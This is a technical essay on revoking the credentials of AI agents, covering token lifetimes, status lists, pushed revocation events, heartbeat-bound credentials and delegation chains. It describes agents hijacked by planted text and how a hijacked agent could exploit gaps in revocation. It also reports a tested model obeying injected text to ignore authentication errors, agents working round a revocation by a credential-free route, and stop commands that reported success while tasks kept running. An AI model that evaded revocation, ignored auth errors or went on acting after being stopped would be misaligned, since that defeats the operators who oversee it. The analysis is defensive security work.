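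Refusing to renew a credential is a form of revocation. The company still has to decide to stop the agent, work out which credentials it holds, and tell every issuer that might renew them. It can do this for the payments agent but not for the contracts agent, whose credentials come from another firm. An issuer that renews automatically will also keep renewing a hijacked agent's credentials as long as the agent passes attestation. Short lifetimes are still useful because the company doesn't have to notify every verifier, but they remove only that step.

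The effects of a credential can also continue after it expires. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have created another token or started a job that no longer checks it. If the payments agent uses its five-minute token to schedule a transfer for Friday, the money may still leave on Friday, long after the token has expired.

Credential lifetimes can also add up. Suppose the company's only response is to stop renewing the payments agent's one-hour certificate. In the certificate's last second, the agent can exchange a planner token for a payment token that lasts another five minutes. The agent could then keep making calls for up to 65 minutes, for a total of 39,000 calls, unless the authorization server ties the payment token to the certificate.

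Whether the company can tolerate misuse for a credential's full lifetime depends on what the agent can do. Thirty seconds of misuse is probably acceptable for a search agent that reads a few invoices. For the payments agent, suppose the company can accept a loss of €50,000 and the token allows up to €5,000 a payment. An attacker could reach that limit with 10 payments, which takes one second at 10 calls a second. With a one-second lifetime, the agent would have to renew its token constantly and would stop at every network delay. With a five-minute lifetime, the payment service would have to limit the agent to one payment every 30 seconds, or keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take it above €50,000.

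## How a revocation reaches every verifier

When a company cannot make token lifetimes short enough to limit the damage, it has to notify the payment service of a revocation before the token expires. The exposure window consists of the time it takes for someone to record the decision at the issuer, for the record to reach the payment service and replace any older answer saved there, and for the service to apply it to connections that are already open.

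### Revocation lists and OCSP

In the oldest method, a certificate authority publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and each verifier downloads the list and keeps it until the next one is due. The payments agent's certificate lasts an hour, so it would usually expire before a daily list could include it.

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the verifier asks a server about one certificate and receives a signed answer, which it may save until the answer expires. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026) point out in *Token Status List (TSL)* that revocation lists scale poorly and that OCSP reveals to a third party which site someone is visiting. A variant called stapling avoids that leak by having the presenter fetch the signed answer and send it with its certificate. The answer is then less current, and a hijacked agent can keep presenting its last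 good answer until that answer expires.

Web browsers that used OCSP usually accepted a certificate if the OCSP server didn't reply, a policy called fail-open. An attacker who controlled the network could therefore block the request and keep using a revoked certificate. A fail-closed verifier rejects any credential whose status it can't check.

### Asking the issuer at each use

With OAuth introspection, the payment service looks up each token at the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) allows the service to cache the response, but not past the token's expiry, and allows highly sensitive systems to disable caching.

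The reply for a revoked or expired token shows only that the token is inactive. Staff at the payment service who want to know why a payment failed therefore have to ask whoever runs the authorization server.

Introspection is also only as accurate as the issuer's records. If the authorization server never linked the planner's token to the one it later issued to the payments agent, revoking the planner's token leaves the payments agent's token "active" at every check.

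The service's operators must decide beforehand whether it should allow or refuse payments when the network is cut and it has no saved answer.

### Published status lists

Looker and colleagues describe a more compact list that works for tokens as well as certificates. The issuer puts in each token the web address of a long row of bits and a position in that row. The bit at that position is 0 if the token is valid and 1 if it is revoked. The statuses of a million tokens fit in 125 kilobytes before compression.

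The issuer signs the list, and any web host can then serve it. The payment service downloads a copy and looks up each token's bit locally, so even an agent making requests at full speed causes no extra traffic to the issuer. The host can't alter the list, but it could serve an old copy.

Each list can therefore carry an expiry time and a refresh interval. How the payment service counts that interval makes a surprising difference. Suppose the issuer signs a new list every 60 seconds and sets the interval to 60 seconds:

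1. The issuer signs a list at 10:00:00, and the company revokes the payments agent's token one second later.
2. The payment service downloads that list at 10:00:59, just before the next one comes out.
3. If the service counts 60 seconds from the download, it uses the old list until 10:01:59, which is 118 seconds after the revocation.
4. If it counts from the time of signing, it looks for a new list at about 10:01:00, which is 59 seconds after the revocation.

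Looker and colleagues recommend the first way of counting because it spreads out the downloads, and the second for critical uses, which surely include payments.

The interval also has to be much shorter than the token's lifetime, or the list adds nothing. A sample list in the draft has a 12-hour interval, which might suit a digital driving licence but would be useless for five-minute tokens. Such tokens also use up positions quickly, because every renewed token needs a new position. 10,000 agents would use 2.88 million positions a day, although the issuer can retire a list once all its tokens have expired.

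During a network cut, the payment service can keep using its copy of the list until the list expires. After that it must not rely on the list, and it should reject the token. In internet standards "should" permits exceptions, so a company that wants its verifiers to always reject the token in this case needs to check how they are configured.

### Pushed security events

The issuer can also notify verifiers when it revokes a credential. Under the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, one system, the transmitter, sends signed event messages to another, the receiver. The transmitter can push each message as it arises, or the receiver can poll for new ones.

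*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event for this framework. One reports that a session has been revoked, and another reports that a certificate or other credential has been revoked. A third reports a change to a claim in a token, such as the holder's role, so the receiver can narrow access without ending it. The profile covers "human or robotic users", so an event can concern an agent.

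The issuer signed the profile's sample message 168 seconds after the session ended. The sample is only an illustration, but a payments agent could make 1,680 calls in that time. Because the message can carry both times, a company can measure this delay in its own systems.

The payment service has to store each revoked identifier until the tokens it covers have expired. If a restart wipes that record, the service will accept those tokens again.

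If the connection that delivers revocations is cut, the payment service can't distinguish the failure from a period with no revocations. It keeps accepting tokens, including revoked ones, so pushed events fail open unless the operators add a safeguard. The OpenID Foundation's *caep-interop* (2026), a draft set of rules for making products work together, requires transmitters to send a test event whenever a receiver requests one. A payment service could request one every 10 seconds and refuse all payments after 30 seconds without a reply.

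### Fail-open or fail-closed

Suppose the company revokes the payments agent's token just after issuing it, and at that moment the connection between the authorization server and the payment service goes down for 10 minutes. The hijacked agent can still reach the payment service. At 10 calls a second, the most it could do is:

| Method, with a five-minute token | Calls if the network works | Calls in the cut, fail-open | Calls in the cut, fail-closed |
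|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection on every call | About 1 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Introspection, answers saved for 30 seconds | 300 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Status list signed every 60 seconds, refreshed 60 seconds after download, expires after 120 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Pushed events that arrive in 2 seconds, with test events | 20 | 3,000 | 300 |

In the fail-open column, the token's expiry is the only limit left, whichever method the company paid for.

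*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives similar figures for how long a revoked agent keeps its access during a network cut. It keeps access for 3,600 seconds with a one-hour OAuth token, 300 seconds with a five-minute certificate, and 3,600 seconds or more with a status list. These figures apply to verifiers that fail open. A service that introspects every call and refuses the call if it gets no answer has no such window, and a status list's expiry can limit the window. The paper's underlying point still holds, because all of these methods need a connection to some authority to be both safe and available.

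When verifiers fail closed, an outage at the authorization server stops every honest agent as well, and an attacker can halt the company's payments by overloading that server. Failing open gives an attacker who already holds a token a reason to overload the server too.

A company can make a different choice for each service. The payment service could refuse payments as soon as its revocation information is 30 seconds old, while the file store lets the search agent read invoices until the agent's token expires. The manager would probably prefer a late payment to a false one, and the supplier can usually wait 10 minutes.

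### The comparison with cached memory

Parakhin argues that computer engineers have already solved a version of this problem. Each core in a processor keeps its own copies of data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches become out of date, so the other cores discard or update them by following a set of rules called a coherence protocol.

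A token is likewise a copy of a decision, and a revocation changes the original. Parakhin matches the four states of a common protocol, MESI, to states of a credential:

| State of the data in a cache | Matching state of a credential |
|---|---|
| Modified: this core has changed the value | The agent may delegate its authority |
| Exclusive: only this core has a copy | One agent holds the credential |
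| Shared: several cores have copies | Several agents hold the same permission |
| Invalid: the copy is out of date | The issuer has revoked the credential |

The comparison is most useful for describing the period between valid and revoked, when the issuer has sent the revocation but has received no confirmation. The unauthorised actions happen during this period. If the agent has delegated its authority, the issuer must also wait for confirmation about every sub-agent. Analyses that treat revocation as instantaneous omit this period and so underestimate the damage.

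The comparison has limits, some of which Parakhin acknowledges. Unlike a network, a processor's wiring guarantees delivery. Parakhin checked that the two sets of rules match by listing the transitions, without a machine-checked proof, and describes the result as inspired by cache coherence rather than a full instance of it. A difference that seems more important for security is that hardware forces a core to discard a stale copy, whereas a hijacked agent can ignore a message that its token is invalid. In a real system the revocation therefore has to reach the verifier, and informing the agent is optional.

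### Parakhin's simulation

Parakhin tested four strategies that correspond to ways of keeping caches correct. The issuer can push a revocation, the agent's credential can go through a periodic check, it can simply expire, or it can run out after a fixed number of uses (the bound described under credential lifetimes). The simulation, written in Python, ran three scenarios. Each combination ran 10 times with different random seeds, which are starting values for the random choices, making 120 runs in all. Time passed in abstract steps:

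| Setting | Bank payments | Fast sales agent | Sudden anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10, with delegation three levels deep | 1 | 5 |
| Actions per step | 0.5 on average for each agent | 100 | 0.7 on average for each agent, then a burst of 12 |
| When the issuer revokes | Step 100 | Step 0 | When a monitor detects the burst |
| Delivery time for a push | 10 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| Time between periodic checks | 40 steps | 23 steps | 10 steps |
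| Credential lifetime | 120 steps | 60 steps | 3,000 steps |
| Uses per credential | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Length of run | 200 steps | 120 steps | 300 steps |

These are the average numbers of unauthorised actions after revocation, with the standard deviation over the 10 runs:

| Strategy | Bank payments | Fast sales agent | Sudden anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 14.9 ± 3.2 | 500 | 108.0 |
| Periodic checks | 35.3 ± 2.9 | 2,400 | 10.8 ± 3.6 |
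| Expiry | 29.9 ± 2.6 | 6,000 | 2,950.8 ± 3.6 |
| Limited uses | 32.3 ± 13.0 | 50 | 16.0 ± 3.7 |

The fast agent takes 100 actions a step, so a push that takes 5 steps allows 500 actions, and a lifetime of 60 steps allows 6,000. Periodic checks allow 2,400 actions, because the 23-step interval is followed by a 1-step delay. With the same 5-step delay as the push, they would have allowed 2,800. Nothing in this scenario is random, so all 10 seeds gave identical results. The runs confirm that the program follows the formulas, but they aren't independent evidence.

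The bank results are close together because the agents are slow. The numbers fit three affected agents that each act every second step, or 1.5 actions a step between them. Expiry did well partly through luck, because the credentials lasted 120 steps and had only 20 left when the revocation came at step 100. A revocation soon after issue would have allowed about six times as many actions. The use-limited credentials varied most because, when the revocation came, some agents had nearly finished their 60 uses and others had just started a new set.

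In the anomaly scenario, periodic checks did 10 times better than push. The push took 10 steps to arrive, and the misbehaving agent made 108 calls in the meantime. The next periodic check came soon after the revocation, so the agent's information was out of date for only 1.9 steps on average. Frequent checks can therefore beat a slow push. Parakhin concludes that the strategies have no fixed ranking, since a different one came first in each scenario.

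The margin in the anomaly case is partly due to the setup, though. With a check every 10 steps, a badly timed revocation could have waited nearly 10 steps and allowed about 120 actions, more than the push allowed. The check also took effect within two steps, so it can't have been subject to the 10-step network delay that slowed the push. The figure for expiry is, if anything, too low, because the run stopped after 300 steps, when the credentials still had about 2,700 left.

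Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about 10 calls a second shouldn't hold credentials limited only by time. This seems too strong if the company can reliably push revocations. At 10 calls a second, a push that arrives within five seconds allows no more calls than a limit of 50 uses. The simulation didn't test a range of speeds to find where one method becomes better than another.

The simulation also had at most 10 agents and no real network. It assumed one issuer that is always right and more reliable than the agents, and it left out network cuts and conflicting copies of the issuer's records. Parakhin expects later tests with more than 100 agents. The formulas carry over to a real deployment, but a company has to measure its own delivery times before using them.

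### Crossing from one organisation to another

Inside one company, the same team can configure the authorization server and every verifier. The contracts agent belongs to another firm with its own authorization server. South and colleagues describe a common pattern for such cases, in which the second organisation exchanges the first organisation's token for a new one that still identifies the original user. This helps auditors, but revoking the first token doesn't cancel the new one, because the second organisation issued it.

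Suppose the company shuts down a hijacked planner that holds such a token from the contracts firm. For that token to stop working, the firm has to receive the company's message and match the planner to its own records, where the planner may have a different identifier. It also has to trust the sender. It should accept revocation messages only about identities that the sender issued, because otherwise strangers could shut off its customers' agents. Finally, it has to find and revoke the tokens that it derived for the planner.

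Each pair of firms also needs a connection in each direction, which makes 9,900 one-way streams among 100 firms.

Okta, which sells identity software, uses the Drift theft to show the problem. The stolen tokens exposed more than 700 organisations, and Okta argues that each one checked the tokens in isolation, with no shared way to flag a revocation. The dates suggest a slightly different lesson, that revocation was quick where one organisation controlled the tokens and much slower to spread beyond it. Salesforce controlled access to its customers' accounts, so one revocation cut off the stolen Salesforce tokens for all of them. Cloudflare was not notified until three days after that revocation, and Google revoked the stolen Drift Email tokens eight days after it.

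Okta calls this a missing protocol. About two weeks after the theft ended, the OpenID Foundation announced that it had approved one, so the industry now mainly needs agreements between firms to use it.

### What has changed since 2025

In October 2025, South and colleagues described revocation as "largely unsolved" for agents that delegate. Their hardest case was a chain of tokens that agents had narrowed offline. If a user withdraws the first agent's access, no clear mechanism immediately revokes access for the agents further down the chain, which may have passed their tokens on again.

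They pointed to Shared Signals and OpenID Provider Commands as part of the answer. The commands let an identity provider tell a service to end a particular account's session. They also distinguished revoking an agent's tokens from removing its identity. An agent whose tokens the company has revoked may still have its registration and be able to use it to get new tokens.

Standards for sending revocations have advanced since then, though unevenly. The OpenID Foundation (2025) describes the final Shared Signals Framework and access-evaluation profile as among the first global standards for sharing security events in real time. In *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, Tulshibagwale (2025) writes that their approval was announced on September 2, 2025, five weeks before the white paper came out, after more than six years of work. Google Workspace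 was offering a beta version that month, according to a mailing-list message from the OpenID Foundation (2025). In October, companies tested their products against the final specifications for the first time (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* documents a product that automatically sends session revocations when an identity's details change.

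Getting different products to behave alike is taking longer. The draft that requires test events went out for public review in July 2026. By September the working group had decided to revise it and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). The status list draft by Looker and colleagues is further along, and in November it was with the editors who publish internet standards. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would make a server revoke all of a user's tokens, but it is one person's draft and was due to expire in August.

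None of this solves the offline case. The access-evaluation profile has no event type for a delegation, but its event for changed credentials allows custom credential types. Two firms could agree to use that event to send the identifier of the planner's block in a Biscuit token. A verifier that received the identifier could refuse every token derived from that block.

But the sender also needs to know which verifiers might see those tokens. A company that runs all its verifiers can send the event to each one. However, an agent that narrows a token offline can pass it to an agent at another firm, which may present it to a service the company doesn't know about. Okta's product for connecting agents to applications works where a single identity provider is in charge, and Okta still describes the case between organisations as an open problem for the industry.

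## Credentials that lapse when the parent agent is stopped

A company that has lost track of which agents hold narrowed tokens can't name those agents in a revocation message. It usually knows which agent started the work, so the natural response is to shut that one down. If the company stops the planner at 10:01:00, the payments agent and the five search agents keep running, because they are separate programs with their own tokens.

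Deochake calls an agent a zombie if verifiers still accept it after its parent has lost its authority. In Deochake's example, a coding assistant hands work to 50 sub-agents and then starts producing insecure patches. The operator stops the assistant, but the sub-agents keep deploying faulty code until their one-hour tokens expire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the same risk, adds that nobody may notice the sub-agents running, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them.

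Agent software doesn't stop agents reliably. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls of several frameworks and reports that A2A cancels one task at a time without guaranteeing success, and that agents in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel continue after a stop if they have already received a message. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents. Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped tasks correctly, and Gemini CLI had no stop command. In the same tests, sub-agents could write outside their workspace whenever their parent could, in 45 of 45 runs, so a sub-agent that keeps running after a stop may have as much authority as its parent did. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) also found frameworks in which a cancelled run could still change outside systems.

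A hijacked payments agent can ignore even a reliable stop signal. Deochake's heartbeat-bound credentials don't rely on the agent to comply, because the payment service refuses any agent that can't present a recent heartbeat. A heartbeat is a short signed message, sent at regular intervals, that shows the parent agent is still authorised.

### How the credential works

The planner is the parent in this example, the payments agent is the child and the payment service is the verifier. The setup has four steps:

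1. The planner derives two further keys from its own private key. One is a heartbeat key pair, which it uses only to sign heartbeats. The other is a secret for creating children's keys. Derivation is a one-way calculation, so a derived key doesn't reveal the key it came from.
2. The planner combines that secret with the payments agent's name to compute a private key for the agent.
3. The planner gives the agent this key and a credential that contains the agent's name, its public key and a "binding", which is a hash of the planner's heartbeat public key and the agent's name.
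4. The payment service saves a copy of the planner's heartbeat public key.

The planner then signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds and sends it to its children:

```
interval  = floor(current time / 10 seconds)
heartbeat = sign(heartbeat private key,
                 hash(heartbeat public key, interval))
```

When the payments agent wants to make a payment, the payment service sends it a random value. The agent signs that value together with the interval number and the heartbeat's signature, and sends the result with its credential. The payment service makes four checks, in this order:

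1. The heartbeat is at most three intervals old by the service's own clock.
2. The planner's signature on the heartbeat is valid.
3. The binding in the credential matches the planner's heartbeat key and the agent's name, so another parent's heartbeat won't work.
4. The agent's own signature is valid.

The payment service can do all this without contacting anyone, because it uses only the agent's message, the saved key, and its own random value and clock. Once the planner stops signing heartbeats, the latest one becomes too old and the first check fails.

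A real payment service needs two checks that the published procedure leaves out. It has to verify the issuer's signature on the credential, because the binding is a hash of public values. Without that check, anyone who had seen a heartbeat could write a credential for their own key. Deochake's OAuth version does this by verifying the token in the normal way first. The service also has to refuse heartbeats dated in the future. The published procedure rejects only old ones, although Deochake's test program rejected both.

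The agent's signature doesn't cover the payee or the amount, so the company should still have the agent sign the request itself, as it should with DPoP. Because the planner can recompute the payments agent's private key, a signature alone doesn't prove which of the two made a payment.

### The older idea of a lease

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced a similar mechanism for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. A lease lets a computer use its copy for a limited term, such as 10 seconds. The server doesn't change the file until each leaseholder has agreed or its lease has expired. For files that many computers read, the server broadcasts regular extensions. To change such a file, it leaves that file's lease out of the next broadcast and waits for it to expire. An agent's access ends in the same way when the heartbeats that extend it stop.

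*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a later Google system in which programs keep a session open by exchanging regular messages with a central server. Each exchange normally extends the session by 12 seconds. A program that loses contact waits another 45 seconds before treating the session as lost.

Chubby's server keeps the record of each session, so anyone who needs to know for certain whether a session is still valid has to ask the server. With heartbeats, a third party checks evidence that arrives with the request. Deochake emphasises this difference because it lets the check work during a network cut. Leases, like processor caches, also rely on honest participants. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee excludes hosts that misbehave arbitrarily, whereas with heartbeats the payment service is responsible for refusing requests.

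### The 41-second bound

The exposure window depends on the maximum age of a heartbeat (*W*), the interval between heartbeats (*Δ*), and the clock error between the planner and the payment service (*ε*).

1. The planner signs the heartbeat for interval *n*, which begins at time *nΔ*. The company could stop the planner immediately afterwards.
2. The payment service accepts this heartbeat during interval *n* and the next *W*/*Δ* intervals.
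3. The last of those intervals ends at *nΔ* + *W* + *Δ*.
4. If the service's clock is slow by *ε*, the service reaches that point *ε* later.

```
exposure window ≤ W + Δ + ε
                = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds
```

The extra interval comes from rounding. The heartbeat carries only an interval number, so the payment service can't tell whether the planner signed it at the start or the end of those 10 seconds. Suppose the company stops the planner just after 10:01:00, an attacker controls the payments agent, and the payment service's clock is one second slow:

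| True time | Age of the newest heartbeat, in intervals, by the service's clock | Payments agent's calls | Calls since the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01:00 | 0 | Accepted | 0 |
| 10:01:11 | 1 | Accepted | 110 |
| 10:01:21 | 2 | Accepted | 210 |
| 10:01:31 | 3 | Accepted | 310 |
| 10:01:41 | 4 | Refused | 410 |

If the company had stopped the planner at 10:01:09, the same heartbeat would have expired at the same moment, so the window would have been 32 seconds.

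Without heartbeats, the payments agent's five-minute token, issued at 10:00:00, would have allowed 2,400 calls after the stop. Heartbeats cut that to 410, a reduction of about five-sixths. But 410 payments of €5,000 still come to €2.05 million, so the payment service must keep its limit on the total. With heartbeats every 2 seconds and a maximum age of 6 seconds, the agent could make only 90 calls in the 9 seconds after the stop.

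The bound starts when the planner signs its last heartbeat, which may be after the company decides to stop it. If the program that signs heartbeats behaved like the tasks in the Claude Code test, it would keep signing after the stop command reported success.

Deochake suggests giving tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats already limit how long a token is usable and the issuer has fewer renewals to handle. This is risky because JSON Web Token software normally ignores claims it doesn't recognise, so a service that nobody has upgraded would accept the token until it expired, even after the heartbeats stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* notes that heartbeats limit surviving authority only where a check covers every use of that authority and every credential derived from it. Heartbeats also don't undo work already under way. Requiring heartbeats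 and also setting a five-minute lifetime would limit how long a service that hasn't been upgraded could accept the token.

### What the experiments found

Deochake implemented the scheme in Python and Rust and ran the benchmarks on one workstation:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every 2 seconds, maximum age 6 | Access ended after 7.8 seconds | Bound of 8 seconds |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds, maximum age 30 | Access ended after 39.2 seconds | Bound of 40 seconds |
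| Calls that agents made after revocation | 48 | 175 with ordinary OAuth tokens |
| 49 agents in four levels, with the root stopped | All 48 others lost access within 16.0 seconds | Bound of 20 seconds |
| Thief with a child's key and a saved heartbeat | Lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation | 3,600 seconds with a one-hour token |
| Extra time per tool call | 0.71% | |

The measured times confirm that the program follows the formula. They don't include clock error, because the test ran on one machine with a single clock. In a smaller test with three levels, the grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second bound. Deochake counts this as a pass. The excess is probably a delay in the test program, but the bound makes no allowance for such delays.

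The paper's headline 90-fold reduction in the exposure window compares 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token. Compared with a five-minute token, the reduction is 7.5-fold. The live test showed a 3.6-fold reduction in calls, from 175 to 48, presumably because it didn't last an hour.

Deochake also reports that no calls succeeded after revocation in a test where planted text told the agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. The model obeyed and tried 10 more calls, but the verifier refused them all. With only guardrails, meaning software that screens a model's inputs and outputs, a hijacked agent made 20 further calls. This result of zero successful calls must cover only calls made after the last heartbeat expired, because the scheme doesn't block earlier ones. The test still shows that the refusal doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

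The live agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and worked in a sandbox on files, code reviews, databases and shell commands. The verifier's arithmetic would be the same with any model, but the tests don't show what a current model would do after losing access. In July, OpenAI's agents responded to a revocation by finding a route that needed no credential.

### When an attacker can make heartbeats

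A thief who takes the planner's heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats indefinitely. Deochake acknowledges that the scheme can't handle this offline. The company has to tell every verifier to stop accepting the key, and during a network cut only the credential's own expiry limits how long the exposure lasts.

The proposed protection is to keep the key in a security chip that never releases it. This prevents copying, but an attacker who controls the planner's program can still ask the chip for signatures, including ones for future intervals. On Deochake's workstation, one heartbeat took 0.052 milliseconds to sign, so a year's supply at 10-second intervals would take less than three minutes. A security chip may be slower, but a day's supply is only 8,640 signatures. After the company stopped the planner, the payments agent could still present an apparently fresh heartbeat every 10 seconds.

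A safer arrangement would move the signing out of the planner and into a small separate program that the model can't influence. This program would sign heartbeats only for the current interval by its own clock. The company would end the planner's authority by stopping this program, even if the planner were still running.

Honest parents also sign heartbeats in advance so that their children can keep working through a planned disconnection. Each advance heartbeat extends the time a child can work after its parent is stopped. If the planner always prepares the next three heartbeats, the payments agent can work for up to 71 seconds. With an hour's supply, it can work for up to 3,641 seconds, which is longer than a five-minute token would allow. Deochake says a small supply reduces false denials without weakening safety, because the company can replace the heartbeat key. But replacing the key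 requires contacting every verifier, which heartbeats are supposed to avoid.

### Slow clocks

A fast clock at the payment service makes heartbeats look older, so the service refuses agents too early, while a slow clock makes them look newer and gives an attacker extra time equal to the lag. In Deochake's tests, the attacker's window was 50 seconds when the clock was 10 seconds slow and 70 seconds when it was 30 seconds slow. Gray and Cheriton found the same asymmetry in leases, where a slow clock at the leaseholder can cause errors but a fast one only adds traffic.

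Ordinary clock drift is a small problem. A computer that never corrects its clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, so it would take more than two weeks to drift by 30 seconds. One that checks a time server normally stays within a tenth of a second. Tampering is more serious, because an attacker who can set the payment service's clock back by an hour can reuse heartbeats that are an hour old. The service should refuse payments if its clock moves backwards by more than a second or two.

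### Stopping one child

Suppose the company wants to stop the payments agent but keep the search agents working. In Deochake's method, the planner stops sending heartbeats to the payments agent. However, the heartbeat is the same for all the planner's children and doesn't name a recipient. If a search agent passes its copy to the payments agent, or the payments agent intercepts one, the payment service will accept it. One of the paper's delivery methods even has agents forward heartbeats to one another.

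Including the child's name in each signed heartbeat would fix this. The planner would then have to sign a separate heartbeat for each child. At the measured speed, signing for 10,000 children would take about half a second out of every 10 seconds.

### Lost heartbeats

The scheme fails closed, so a legitimate agent that stops receiving heartbeats also loses access. Deochake simulated 100 agents over 100 intervals, with a maximum age of three intervals, and counted how often the verifier refused an honest agent. Such an agent should lose access only after four losses in a row, but the simulation produced many more refusals than that at low loss rates:

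| Heartbeats lost | Honest requests refused in the simulation | Expected from four losses in a row | Expected if agents also start without a heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.0006% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 0.39% | 0.16% | 0.40% |
| 30% | 1.24% | 0.81% | 1.20% |

The last column fits much better, which suggests that most refusals at low loss rates came from agents that missed their first heartbeat. A parent could avoid these refusals by handing over a current heartbeat with the credential. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced refusals at 10% loss to 0.01% without lengthening the exposure window. Cutting the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 raised refusals at 10% loss from 0.15% to 1.11%.

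The simulation treated heartbeat losses as independent, but real losses tend to come together. If the planner's network connection fails, all its children stop within about 40 seconds, and an attacker who can block heartbeats can cause the same outage. Deochake considers this unacceptable for critical work unless the operators add safeguards. The payments agent can wait, but an agent that manages a hospital's equipment might need a different fallback.

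### A hijacked agent in the middle

The payments agent may itself start a helper, for example to pay one invoice. The delegation chain then runs from the planner to the payments agent to the helper. Each parent has its own heartbeat key. When the helper calls the payment service, the published procedure checks the payments agent's heartbeat but not the planner's.

An attacker who controls the payments agent can exploit this:

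1. The company stops the planner at 10:01:00.
2. By 10:01:41, the payment service refuses the payments agent's calls.
3. The payments agent still has its own heartbeat key and keeps signing heartbeats for the helper.
4. The helper's calls pass all four checks, so the attacker sends payments through the helper.

With Deochake's 24-hour tokens, the helper could make up to 864,000 further calls. The scheme allows a parent agent to issue credentials. If the payment service accepts new ones from the payments agent, the attacker can also replace the helper when its token expires.

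The 49-agent test does not rule this out. Stopping the root cut off all four levels, but Deochake describes no middle agent that kept signing after the root stopped. Deochake also notes that the number of signatures to verify grows with the depth of the hierarchy, which suggests that verifiers are meant to check every level. But the published procedure has no step for this, and the proof of the bound considers only one parent.

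Honest middle agents don't fully solve the problem either. If the payments agent stops signing heartbeats once the planner's are too old, it may sign its last one 41 seconds after the stop. The helper could then keep its access for roughly another 41 seconds, or about 82 in total, and each further level would add about 41 more.

To close the gap, the payment service has to check every ancestor. The helper's message would include the latest heartbeats of both the payments agent and the planner, together with their credentials, so the service could confirm who started whom. The payments agent could withhold the planner's heartbeat but couldn't forge one, and withholding it would only cut off the helper. Each extra heartbeat adds 168 bytes and about 0.08 milliseconds, plus the time needed to check one more credential. The window stays at 41 seconds however long the chain is, because the service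 compares every heartbeat with its own clock.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states a similar rule for delegations in general: a child's authority must end no later than its parent's, and the record should include the longest revocation delay the company will tolerate. The verifier has to enforce this rule, since a hijacked payments agent would write a later end date.

The company could instead tie every credential directly to the planner's heartbeat. This is simpler, and stopping the planner would stop the whole tree within 41 seconds. But stopping the payments agent would no longer stop its helper, so the company would need a second heartbeat to cut off one branch.

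Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, identify the same leak in agents that replace or copy themselves. If an agent is revoked while one of its descendants is offline, a grandchild can later present a saved grant that still looks valid. Their protocol keeps a central record of every agent's ancestry and checks all of an agent's ancestors at each protected action. Once an ancestor is revoked, the protocol refuses all its descendants, including any that start later.

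This closes the gap without heartbeats, but the service has to check the central record before every action and refuse the action when it can't. That is reasonable for the payment service, which should stop paying anyway when its revocation information is out of date. Heartbeats from every ancestor suit verifiers that often lose contact with the company, such as a contracts service at another firm, as long as that firm saved the right keys while it was still connected.

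## Which agents should lose access

If the system checks every ancestor, all the agents below the planner lose access when the planner loses its authority. That is the right response if an attacker controls the planner, but too drastic if a thief has copied one token from a log. It is also doubtful for an agent that works for another department as well. The company has to decide which agents a revocation should cover before sending it.

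### Four meanings of "revoke"

An operator who wants to revoke access may have any of these targets in mind:

| What the company withdraws | In the payments example | When it fits | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | The payments agent's current token | A thief copied the token, but the agent is behaving normally | The agent, with a new token |
| One agent | Everything the payments agent holds, whoever granted it | Planted text or a wrong goal controls the agent, or a thief has its private key | Agents that don't depend on it |
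| One delegation | The planner's grant to the payments agent | The job has ended, or the planner should never have made the grant | The agent, under any grants from others |
| Everything below a point | The planner and all agents with authority from it | An attacker controls the planner and may have started new agents | Agents with no link to the planner |

Revoking too little can let an attacker regain access. If planted text controls the payments agent and the company revokes only the agent's current token, the agent can exchange the planner's token for another one. Withdrawing the planner's delegation prevents this, but the agent keeps any authority it has from someone else. If an agent's private key is stolen, the company should revoke the whole agent, even if it is working correctly, because verifiers can't tell it from the thief. The agent can return to work once it has a new key.

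The company can cut off only the targets its software can identify. In Entra Agent ID, a Microsoft service for managing agents' identities, administrators create agents from a shared template called a blueprint. Microsoft attaches the credentials to the blueprint, so one stolen credential affects every agent made from it. Disabling the blueprint stops all its agents from signing in, which Microsoft suggests for a temporary stop or an investigation. Deleting it also removes the agents' identities, and administrators have 30 days to undo the deletion. UCAN revocations are permanent, so anyone who revokes a delegation by mistake has to issue a new one.

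### An agent with two parents

Suppose a register agent keeps the company's supplier register up to date. The planner uses it for invoices, and the purchasing department's agent uses it for orders. The register agent passes simple questions to a lookup agent. The contracts agent still belongs to another firm.

```
finance manager    → planner → payments agent → helper
                     planner → contracts agent
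                     planner → register agent → lookup agent
purchasing manager → purchasing agent → register agent
```

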